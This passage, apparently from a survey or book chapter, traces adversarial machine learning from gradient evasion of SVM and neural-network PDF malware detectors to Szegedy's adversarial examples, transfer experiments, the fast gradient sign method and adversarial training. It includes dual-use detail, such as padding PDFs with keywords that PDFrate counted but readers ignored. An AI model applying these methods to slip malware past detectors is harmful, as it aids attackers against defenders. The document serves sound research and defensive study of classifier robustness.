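where a positive score means malicious. The attacker starts at (1, 0), which scores 0.96, and can only increase the features. Adding everything in the legitimate file gives (1, 1), which scores 0.1, so the classifier still catches it. Pushing the second feature up to 3, as an attacker might do against a linear model, gives 0.09. Someone who tried only these two attacks would think the classifier robust. But any value of the second feature between about 1.2 and 2.1 evades it, and 1.5 scores −0.08.

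Šrndić and Laskov had pointed out that evading an RBF SVM is a nonconvex optimisation problem, so no method is guaranteed to find the best solution. But an attacker needs only a point on the wrong side of the boundary. Biggio and Roli say that when they read the paper, they wondered what an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would do, and the gradient of the classifier's score seemed the obvious tool for building one.

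### Descending the score

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a general attack. Its eight authors included Šrndić and all three from the 2012 poisoning paper, so the two researchers who had reported that the RBF SVM was robust also helped refute their own explanation for it.

Let g(x) be the classifier's score before thresholding, with high values for malicious inputs. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

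minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance suited to the application and d_max is the perturbation budget. Further constraints can describe what the attacker is able to change. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, for example, and x ≥ x⁰ means that the features can only increase.

Unlike in poisoning, the classifier is fixed, so the attacker doesn't need bilevel optimisation, only the gradient of g with respect to the input. Biggio and colleagues derived it for three kinds of model:

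- For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, and the gradient is w.
- For an SVM with an RBF kernel, it is −2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).
- For a neural network with one hidden layer, let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Hidden unit k outputs δₖ = σ(Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ), and the network outputs g = σ(h), with h = Σₖ wₖδₖ + b. The chain rule gives ∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖδₖ(1 − δₖ)vₖᵢ.

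The linear gradient is the same everywhere, so the best direction never changes. The other two gradients depend on x, so the attacker recomputes them after every step. In the two-feature example, the gradient at the start is (0.27, −0.27). Lowering the first feature would reduce the score, but the attacker can't do that, so they raise the second until the score stops falling, at about 1.5.

After the input crosses the boundary, the attack keeps lowering the score until it reaches its budget. Biggio and colleagues chose this because a defender can catch an input that has barely crossed by adjusting the threshold slightly. In the example, a file with a second feature of 1.2 scores about −0.02. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.05 would catch that file but cause more false alarms, and it would still miss the file with a second feature of 1.5.

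Biggio and Roli call these maximum-confidence attacks. In much of the later work on deep networks, researchers looked instead for the smallest change that flips the decision. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget. The tester can then repeat the attack with increasing budgets and plot how quickly the error rises.

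### The mimicry term

Plain gradient descent can stop at a local minimum where the classifier still flags the input, or move into a region that contains no training data. The classifier's score compares one class with the other and does not measure how common similar data are, so its value in an empty region is close to arbitrary. If the attacker uses a surrogate, the surrogate and the target may well classify inputs there differently.

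Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the input towards legitimate data:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers the n legitimate examples that the attacker has. Each one contributes a bump that peaks at the example and whose width depends on the bandwidth h (unrelated to the h in the neural network). Together the bumps estimate how common legitimate inputs are near x. The attacker sets the strength of the pull with λ, and λ = 0 gives plain descent on g. The pull makes the path to the boundary less direct, and the path usually takes more changes.

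The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop when a step lowers F by less than a small amount ε.

The published pseudocode mistakenly reverses the subtraction in step 4, which would end the attack after its first successful step. When features are whole-number counts, the attacker replaces step 2 with the single permitted change that best matches the direction of descent.

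### Results on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first used handwritten digits to make the attack visible. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to distinguish 3 from 7, then altered a 3 so that the SVM would classify it as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, or about 6 per pixel if spread evenly, and the attack reached this limit after 500 steps. Without mimicry, the SVM reliably misclassified the image even though it looked only faintly like a 7. With mimicry, at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a blend of the two digits.

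Biggio and Roli later described these images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but according to the 2013 paper, the target was an SVM with a linear kernel. The paper's evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from PDF files.

Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDFs and split them at random, five times, into equal halves for training and testing. The features counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. An attacker can easily add new objects to a PDF but can hardly remove one without corrupting the file, so the attack could only increase the counts. The l1 distance was therefore the number of added keywords, and its limit ranged from 0 to 50. They set each classifier's threshold to give false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files and measured the share of malicious files the classifier missed. With roughly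 250 legitimate files in each test set, that threshold depended on one or two files, so small differences between the curves mean little.

Linear SVMs missed almost every malicious file once 5 to 10 keywords had been added, whatever the value of C. The attack on them is very simple. It keeps adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until that keyword's count reaches the cap of 100, and then moves on to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel withstood more added keywords, but they too missed more files as the number grew. The earlier test had suggested that the nonlinear kernel made SVMs immune to evasion, but it only made evasion harder.

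The detector that Šrndić and Laskov had built used different features and hundreds of times more data than the one Biggio and colleagues attacked, so the experiment provides little evidence of how hard their system was to evade. But it does undercut the reason Šrndić and Laskov gave for its robustness, because an attacker can use the gradient to find changes to the original features without inverting the kernel's transformation.

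### Attacking a copy of the classifier

All these results assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues also tested a gray-box attacker, who has neither the classifier's parameters nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 files, a fifth as many as the classifier was trained on, and labels them with the classifier's outputs. The attacker then trains a surrogate of the same type on the labeled files and runs the gradient attack on the surrogate.

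Without mimicry, the attack with limited knowledge worked only slightly less often than the one with full knowledge. The attacker didn't need the target's labels, since the target classified nearly all the files correctly and the true labels therefore gave similar results. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) reports that evading most of the classifiers took 30 to 40 added keywords.

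According to Biggio and Roli, this was the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer. The conditions favoured transfer because the surrogate used the same learning algorithm as the target, and its 100 files came from the same collection of 1,000. The experiment didn't show that an attack on one kind of model would fool a different kind, or that an attacker with poorly matched data would succeed.

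Biggio and colleagues also changed only the feature values and never built the corresponding PDFs, as Maiorca and colleagues point out. Biggio's group argued that real files would be easy to make, since an attacker can insert comments to raise the /Comment count or pages to raise /PageLayout.

### Why the neural networks looked robust

The experiment also tested neural networks with a single hidden layer, which seemed much more robust to plain gradient descent than either kind of SVM. For most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without evading the network.

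The reason is the factor g(1 − g) in the gradient. At the boundary, where h = 0 and g = 0.5, the factor is 0.25. For a file that the network classifies as malicious with high confidence, for example with h = 10, it is about 0.00005. Lowering h from 10 to 9 moves the file towards the boundary but lowers g by less than 0.0001, so an attack that stops when its steps no longer noticeably reduce g will stop there. The factors δₖ(1 − δₖ) have the same effect when the hidden units are close to 0 or 1.

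The mimicry term does not depend on the network, so it still gives the attack a direction to follow even where g is flat. With λ = 500, it pulled the files towards legitimate ones until they reached a region where g fell again, and the attack evaded the networks far more often. It also helped against some RBF SVMs, which also have flat regions and local minima. It made the attack worse against linear SVMs, because the direct path was already the best.

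The networks thus seemed robust because the attack was weak, an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking. Part of this weakness came from minimising g. An attacker could have minimised h instead, since h rises and falls with g. This would have removed the outer factor but not the flatness of the hidden units.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied the same problem in RBF SVMs. They trained two on a two-dimensional data set, one with γ = 100 and one with γ = 10,000, which makes the kernel much narrower. Both classified every test point correctly. Under the first model, gradient descent led two sample points to the boundary. Under the second, the score was nearly flat over large areas, and the same points either moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps to reach it. On digit and spam data,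 a small decrease in γ could sharply increase the attack's success rate.

Han and Rubinstein conclude that a well-chosen γ can protect an SVM from gradient descent without reducing its accuracy. This guarantee is limited, because they counted an attack as successful only if it worked within 30 steps, and the score can be flat even when the boundary is close. Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry test had already shown that one attack's failure is weak evidence that another will fail.

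### The 2014 test on real files

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tried the gradient attack on a system in use: PDFrate, an online service built by other researchers that scores how likely an uploaded PDF is to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees vote, with 202 features such as the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. Its designers had published descriptions of 135 of these features. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of those freely and increase another 33.

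Šrndić and Laskov produced real PDFs by exploiting a difference between PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers. A reader starts at the end of the file, where a trailer gives the position of a table of the file's objects, and jumps to that table, skipping anything between the table and the trailer. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end, so it counted any text inserted in that gap. If a file contained the keyword "obj" five times, inserting "obj obj" raised the count to seven without changing what a reader would display or run. They confirmed with a separate analysis service that the altered files were still malicious.

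Many features depend on one another, so the finished files only approximated the computed solutions. In one case, the gradient attack computed a file size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name with no characters. The file built from this solution had 26,782 bytes and an author's name of 11 characters.

PDFrate uses a random forest, which has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps. The researchers therefore ran the gradient attack, including its mimicry term, on an RBF SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. They also tried a stronger version of their earlier mimicry attack, which imitated 30 legitimate files in turn and kept the version that best fooled a local classifier. They tested both attacks on 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attack, PDFrate gave 97 of them a maliciousness score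 of 100%.

When Šrndić and Laskov knew only the features and trained the SVM on their own data, the gradient attack lowered the median score to about a third. When they also had PDFrate's training data, the median fell to 29%. Plain mimicry lowered the median to 42% with the least knowledge and 28% with the most. If PDFrate had flagged files that scored above 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except the least informed mimicry attack. Knowing the features mattered most, and also knowing the training data and the exact algorithm helped fairly little.

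The attack transferred even though the surrogate and the target were different kinds of model and their training data matched poorly. The difference in models made this a harder test of transfer than the one in 2013. The SVM trained on substitute data classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it mistook more than a quarter of the attack files for legitimate ones before anyone had altered them.

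After the gradient attack, the surrogate SVMs, which used nonlinear kernels, placed all 100 files well inside the legitimate region. Šrndić and Laskov judged that the attack would very likely have evaded PDFrate completely if it had used such an SVM, a kind of classifier they had described a year earlier as almost immune.

Some of PDFrate's weaknesses were specific to that system. It was a research project with published features, and the attacked model was not being retrained. Maiorca and colleagues note that a parser that reads files as a PDF reader does would make the inserted text useless. An attacker would then have to change content that PDF readers process, which would be more likely to break the exploit.

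PDFrate's designers had also proposed defending it by altering some of the malicious training files as an attacker would and retraining the classifier on them. Biggio and colleagues had also suggested adding attack samples to the training set. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked well when the defender anticipated the attack. They first trained a classifier against the designers' version of the attack, which gave the most informative features random values typical of legitimate files. Its accuracy on altered files fell below 10% when they used their own mimicry attack instead. Training on the mimicry attack restored its accuracy.

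Šrndić and Laskov did not retest their own 2013 detector. Šrndić later extended it into Hidost, which also handles Flash files (*Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, 2017). Maiorca and colleagues report that other researchers evaded both Hidost and PDFrate with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a file, queries the detector, and keeps the versions that score best. That attack could add content and also delete it, which Šrndić and Laskov had ruled out in their original test. It also ran the altered files to make sure the exploit still worked.

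## The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples in image networks

The researchers who evaded PDF detectors were testing whether a classifier could withstand an opponent, but the work that made the same weakness famous in deep networks began as an attempt to understand how those networks classify images. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, said in an interview with the data company Scale AI that he found the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years. According to *What are adversarial examples?*, a set of notes on a Stanford lecture, he was using gradients to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another, and the network's output changed even though the picture looked almost the same.

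Szegedy had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on several odd properties of networks, but other contributors dropped out, and most of what remained was about these images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted the paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, on 21 December 2013. Ian Goodfellow, one of its seven authors, recalled in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper.

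### What the units of a network represent

The first property concerned the units in a network's upper layers. Researchers often interpreted a unit by looking for a common theme in the images that activate it most. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's outputs for image x, these are the images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which mixes all the units, and tried this on MNIST digits and on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising photographs. The random directions also produced groups of images with a common theme, such as dogs with brown heads. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the separate units.

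This evidence depends on people judging what a handful of images have in common. A statistician's slides from November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, object that people readily find themes in random lists. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used photographs in which annotators had marked objects, materials, colours and other concepts. They counted a unit as a detector if the region where it was most active overlapped enough with a marked concept. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units in one layer of an AlexNet, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information. So, at least in that layer, individual units detected more of these concepts than random combinations of units did.

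### The nearest image with another label

The second property concerned stability. At the time, some researchers argued that deep networks generalise far from their training data, for example to the same object seen from a new angle, where the pixels are completely different. They took it for granted that networks also generalise close to the data. If x is a training image and r a small enough change, the network should still give x + r the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest change that breaks it:

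minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is an image with m pixel values, r is the change to each value, and ‖r‖₂ is its l2 length. The classifier f returns a label, and l is the wrong label the searcher chose. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white.

The condition f(x + r) = l either holds or fails, so it has no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

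minimise c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the network confidently assigns the label l, and the constant c > 0 sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. They solved the problem for a given c with box-constrained L-BFGS, which keeps the pixel values within set limits. L-BFGS estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, so it usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. They then repeated the search with different values of c.

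Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 0.3, and a classifier assigns label l to any brightness p above 0.5, with loss log(1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))). With c = 1, the penalty on change is small and the solution overshoots to a brightness of 0.72. With c = 4 it stops at 0.54, and with c = 6 it stops at 0.46, where the label has not changed. The shortest successful change comes from the largest c that still works, just below 5. Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum c, which is backwards for their formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the method with the squared distance and describes finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

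The penalty method would find the minimum distance to an adversarial example if the loss were convex. A network's loss is not convex, so the method gives only an upper bound on that distance, and a closer adversarial example may exist.

The benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) calls this type of attack minimum-norm and the type used on the PDF files fixed-budget. A minimum-norm attack gives the results for all budgets in one run, since the accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. For this reason, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), by Scionis, Melis and colleagues including Biggio and Roli, recommends combinations of minimum-norm attacks. It also found that rankings of defences based on one budget are unstable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, changing the l2 budget moved 17 defences by at least five places.

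### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where x′ is the altered image, x the original and n the number of values. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and found changes that made it label every one "ostrich". They say they chose the published examples at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, which people could hardly see even with the two images side by side.

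They also attacked the very large network that Quoc Le and colleagues had trained on unlabelled images. A classifier built on its features recognised cars but missed them after small changes to the images. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example close to the original.

On MNIST, adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for another, both with two hidden layers, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hard for people to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial examples are therefore very hard to find by chance, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed them.

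The changes to digits were larger than those to photographs, both per pixel and relative to the differences between classes. Over 784 pixels, a distortion of 0.06 is an l2 length of about 1.7. In a comparison of digits that left out the 1s, Goodfellow lists a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. Most pairs of different digits are much farther apart, but the photographs misclassified as ostriches are still the more surprising result because they were changed less.

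### Which examples fool other models

An adversarial example might exploit an accident of one network's training. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took the altered MNIST training images that fooled one model and gave them to five others. Three of the six models were linear classifiers, trained with a weak, medium or strong penalty on large weights. Two were the networks above, one with 100 units in each hidden layer and the other with 200. The last was a linear classifier that used 400 features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Each row of the table shows the model the examples were made to fool, and each column shows the percentage error of the model that received them.

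| Made against | Distortion | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
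| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Unaltered images | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The diagonal is 100% by construction. The other figures need comparing with the bottom row, because the linear models already make many errors on unaltered images. The strongly penalised linear model misclassifies 21.2% of them, so its 21.1% error on examples made against the 100-100 network is not evidence of transfer.

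Transfer between the two networks with hidden layers was modest. Examples made against the 200-200 network fooled the 100-100 network 20.3% of the time, and examples made against the 100-100 network fooled the 200-200 network 6.6% of the time. The high transfer rates came from the examples with the largest distortions, but size alone can't explain them. Examples made against the medium linear model, at a distortion of 0.1, caused 35.9% errors on the 100-100 network, while random noise three times as large caused 5%. The direction of the change also mattered, and quite different models shared some of the harmful directions.

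Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples tend to remain hard for other models to classify. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which Goodfellow also worked on, later described the same example as "often" fooling classifiers with different architectures or training sets. For the smallest changes, "sometimes" would fit the table in the 2013 paper better. A minimum-norm example barely crosses the boundary of the model it was made against, so another model's slightly different boundary can easily leave it on the correct side. Biggio and colleagues, by contrast, had pushed their PDF files well past the boundary.

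### Networks trained on different images

All six models had learned from the same images, which might explain the errors they shared. So Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained a 100-100 network and a 123-456 network on the first half and another 100-100 network on the second, then altered test images. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images.

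At distortions of about 0.06, examples made against the two first-half networks raised the second-half network's error to 5.9% and 5.1%. Examples made against the second-half network raised the error of both first-half networks to 8.2%. Random noise of the same size left the error between 2.2% and 2.6%, so the adversarial examples transferred a little better than noise.

Szegedy and colleagues then kept the direction of each change and enlarged it to a distortion of 0.1. Examples made for the two networks trained on the first half of the data caused error rates of 43% and 22% on the network trained on the second half. Examples made for that network caused error rates of 27% and 50% on the other two. Noise of the same size still caused error rates under 3%. Between the two networks that shared a training set, the rates were 96% and 98%. Shared data thus accounted for much of the transfer,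 but substantial transfer occurred without it.

These conditions favoured transfer, since both halves came from the same collection and all three networks were of the same general type. Szegedy and colleagues did not report transfer rates for AlexNet or any other convolutional network, the type used for photographs.

### The smoothness claim and the linear classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues said their main result was that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods does not hold for deep networks. A Gaussian kernel treats nearby inputs as similar, so a small change to the input can change an SVM's score only a little, by an amount that depends on the kernel's width. The steepest slope of exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two inputs, is √(2γ/e), which is about 0.6 for γ = 0.5 and about 86 for γ = 10,000. Kernel methods can therefore be very sensitive to small changes too,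 and a network is a continuous function, so the contrast is one of degree.

The MNIST results do not support even that contrast. A linear classifier is as smooth as a classifier can be, because its scores change at the same rate everywhere and never by more than the length of the weight vector times the length of the change in the input. Yet the weakly penalised linear model fell to 0% accuracy at a distortion of 0.062, between the figures for the two deeper networks. Stronger penalties raised the required distortion to 0.1 and 0.14, but raised the test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and 20%. The autoencoder model needed a distortion of 0.086 and had a test error of 1.9%, so the best combination of accuracy and resistance came from a model with a hidden layer.

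The experiments refute the assumption that a low test error guarantees correct answers on inputs close to the data. They don't show that depth causes the failure, and Szegedy and colleagues tested no kernel method for comparison. In slides from November 2014, the statistician suggested trying an SVM. Biggio and colleagues had already evaded SVMs in 2013, though they had not looked for the smallest change that would work.

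*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that readers often interpreted the results as a flaw specific to deep networks. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow called this a misconception and reported that he and his colleagues had produced adversarial examples for every model they tested, including nearest-neighbour classifiers. By then he thought networks were vulnerable because they behaved too much like linear models.

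He also rejected the 2013 paper's idea that adversarial examples sit in small pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the examples might be extremely improbable yet lie near almost every image, much as there are rational numbers near every number. The analogy can't be exact, because if a continuous network scores the wrong label highest by a clear margin at one point, it also scores that label highest throughout a small ball around the point, whereas the rational numbers take up no volume.

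### A bound for each layer

To measure instability without running an attack, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer can stretch a change. If a layer computes max(0, Wx + b), taking the maximum never increases the distance between two points, so the layer stretches a change by at most the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Multiplying these factors gives a limit L for the whole network:

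‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖, where L = L₁L₂…L_K

Here φ(x) is the output of the last of K layers. The factors were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of all eight is about 790,000.

Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small L would prove that a network has no adversarial examples within some distance, but a large L doesn't prove that it has any. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The product of the layers' limits is 100, yet together the layers leave positive inputs unchanged. The bound is also too loose to certify AlexNet. If the top two class scores differ by 10, it guarantees that the label stays the same only for input changes shorter than about 0.00001. According to the November 2014 slides, L also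 describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, while adversarial examples depend on the network's behaviour near real images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large layer limits during training but did not test this.

The bound also does not explain why adversarial examples transfer. Some recent work on this question connects the paper's two properties through superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker can use these overlaps. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 1.

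In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks whose features they knew. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Transfer between two networks depended on whether they had arranged their features alike. When the input features were independent, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred, but when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. That would fit the MNIST result, since two halves of one dataset have much the same correlations.

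Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The linear classifiers of 2013 had no hidden layer in which features could be superposed, so their adversarial examples probably need another explanation. Gorton and Lewis find signs that adversarial training reduces superposition in a real image network, but they could not vary superposition there directly, and they say the field still has no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reproduces the reduction in toy models, where adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 of 100 features that Elimadi had made weak.

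### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial examples might also be useful training data if they exposed errors that networks had in common. Szegedy and colleagues compared training on them to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of finding training examples that a model gets wrong and emphasizing them. They trained a 100-100 network on MNIST with a pool of adversarial examples mixed into the training set, and kept replacing part of the pool with examples made against the current network.

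The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The error improved only when the researchers also altered the outputs of each hidden layer and trained the layers above on the results. Adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than altered images.

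All these figures are errors on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to improve generalisation, and they did not report whether a new attack on the retrained network needed a larger change to the image. The slides of November 2014 raise the possibility that such training only moves the adversarial examples elsewhere. Checking this on a large scale would have taken a lot of computation, as would the training itself, because every new example required a series of L-BFGS searches. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the amount of computation as the reason adversarial training was not yet practical.

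## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 needed a long search for every image. In December 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, replaced the search with a single gradient calculation. Their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas others had blamed the 2013 results on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

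### How small changes add up

The argument starts with a single linear unit, which computes w·x. An attacker who adds a change η to the input changes the output by w·η. Suppose no entry of η may be larger than ε, which is an l∞ budget. The output then rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative:

w·η = ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

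A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the output moves by about 10.5. If the attacker picked the signs at random and the weights were all equal in size, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be εm√n, or about 0.03. This is why random noise did little harm in the 2013 experiments, while a change of the same size in the right direction did a lot.

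### One step along the sign of the gradient

A network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss may be nearly so. The fast gradient sign method treats it as linear and takes the best step for that case:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each entry of the input changes by the full ε. The attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

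For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change within the budget. The model computes the score w·x + b, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), where y is +1 or −1. The gradient with respect to x is −yw times a positive number, so the attack subtracts εy sign(w) from the input. This lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The gradient points the same way everywhere, so an attacker would gain nothing by taking smaller steps and recomputing it. On the MNIST digits 3 and 7, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%.

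The attack also worked on models for which it is only an approximation. With ε = 0.25 on all ten digits, softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images altered with ε = 0.1.

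The digit results relied on large changes to the images. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an l2 length of 7, about four times the typical distortion in the 2013 MNIST experiments. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy defend this choice by arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. A much smaller change, with ε = 0.007, was invisible in a photograph but still changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave the photograph.

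"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether the errors were quirks of individual networks that would disappear when the predictions of several networks were averaged. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples designed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those designed to fool only one member.

### The first practical adversarial training

With such a cheap attack, a designer can make new adversarial examples at every step of training. The loss becomes an average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered input:

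½J(θ, x, y) + ½J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

For logistic regression the second term has a closed form, log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). It penalises large weights, but the penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. (The published formula multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well, which would reward large weights on negative examples.)

Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The team then enlarged the hidden layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The average test error over five runs fell to 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for a network of that size without adversarial training.

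The training also gave some protection, which the 2013 paper had not measured. The error on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

The 17.9% error rate probably understates the trained network's vulnerability. Examples made against the original network caused an error of 19.6% on the trained one, slightly more than examples made with the trained network's own gradients. An attacker using the trained network's own gradients should do at least as well, so the one-step attack was probably missing some of the network's weak points. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found the same problem in other networks. Training on one-step examples had curved the loss surface around the data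 so that a single step no longer led to an adversarial example, which is a form of gradient masking. According to *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), the surface became extremely nonlinear when training used attacks of one or two steps, and nearly linear with four or more. Later adversarial training therefore mostly uses attacks of several steps.

### What caution costs an RBF network

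If linearity makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples, a highly nonlinear model should resist them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested a shallow RBF network, a close relative of the Gaussian-kernel SVM. Its confidence in a class falls as the input x moves away from a centre μ, roughly as exp(−β‖x − μ‖²) for some constant β. A linear unit's confidence keeps rising as the input moves farther in the direction of the unit's weights.

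At ε = 0.25 the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The maxout network assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of images of pure random noise. Softmax regression did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

The paper calls RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when fooled. This helps only if the system can decline to answer. A malware detector has to either block a file or let it through, and Biggio and colleagues had evaded RBF SVMs in 2013 when the classifier faced the same binary choice. The test was also lenient, because the fast gradient sign method assumes a linear loss and so suits an RBF network worse than any other model in the paper. An attack that recomputed its gradient might have been more effective.

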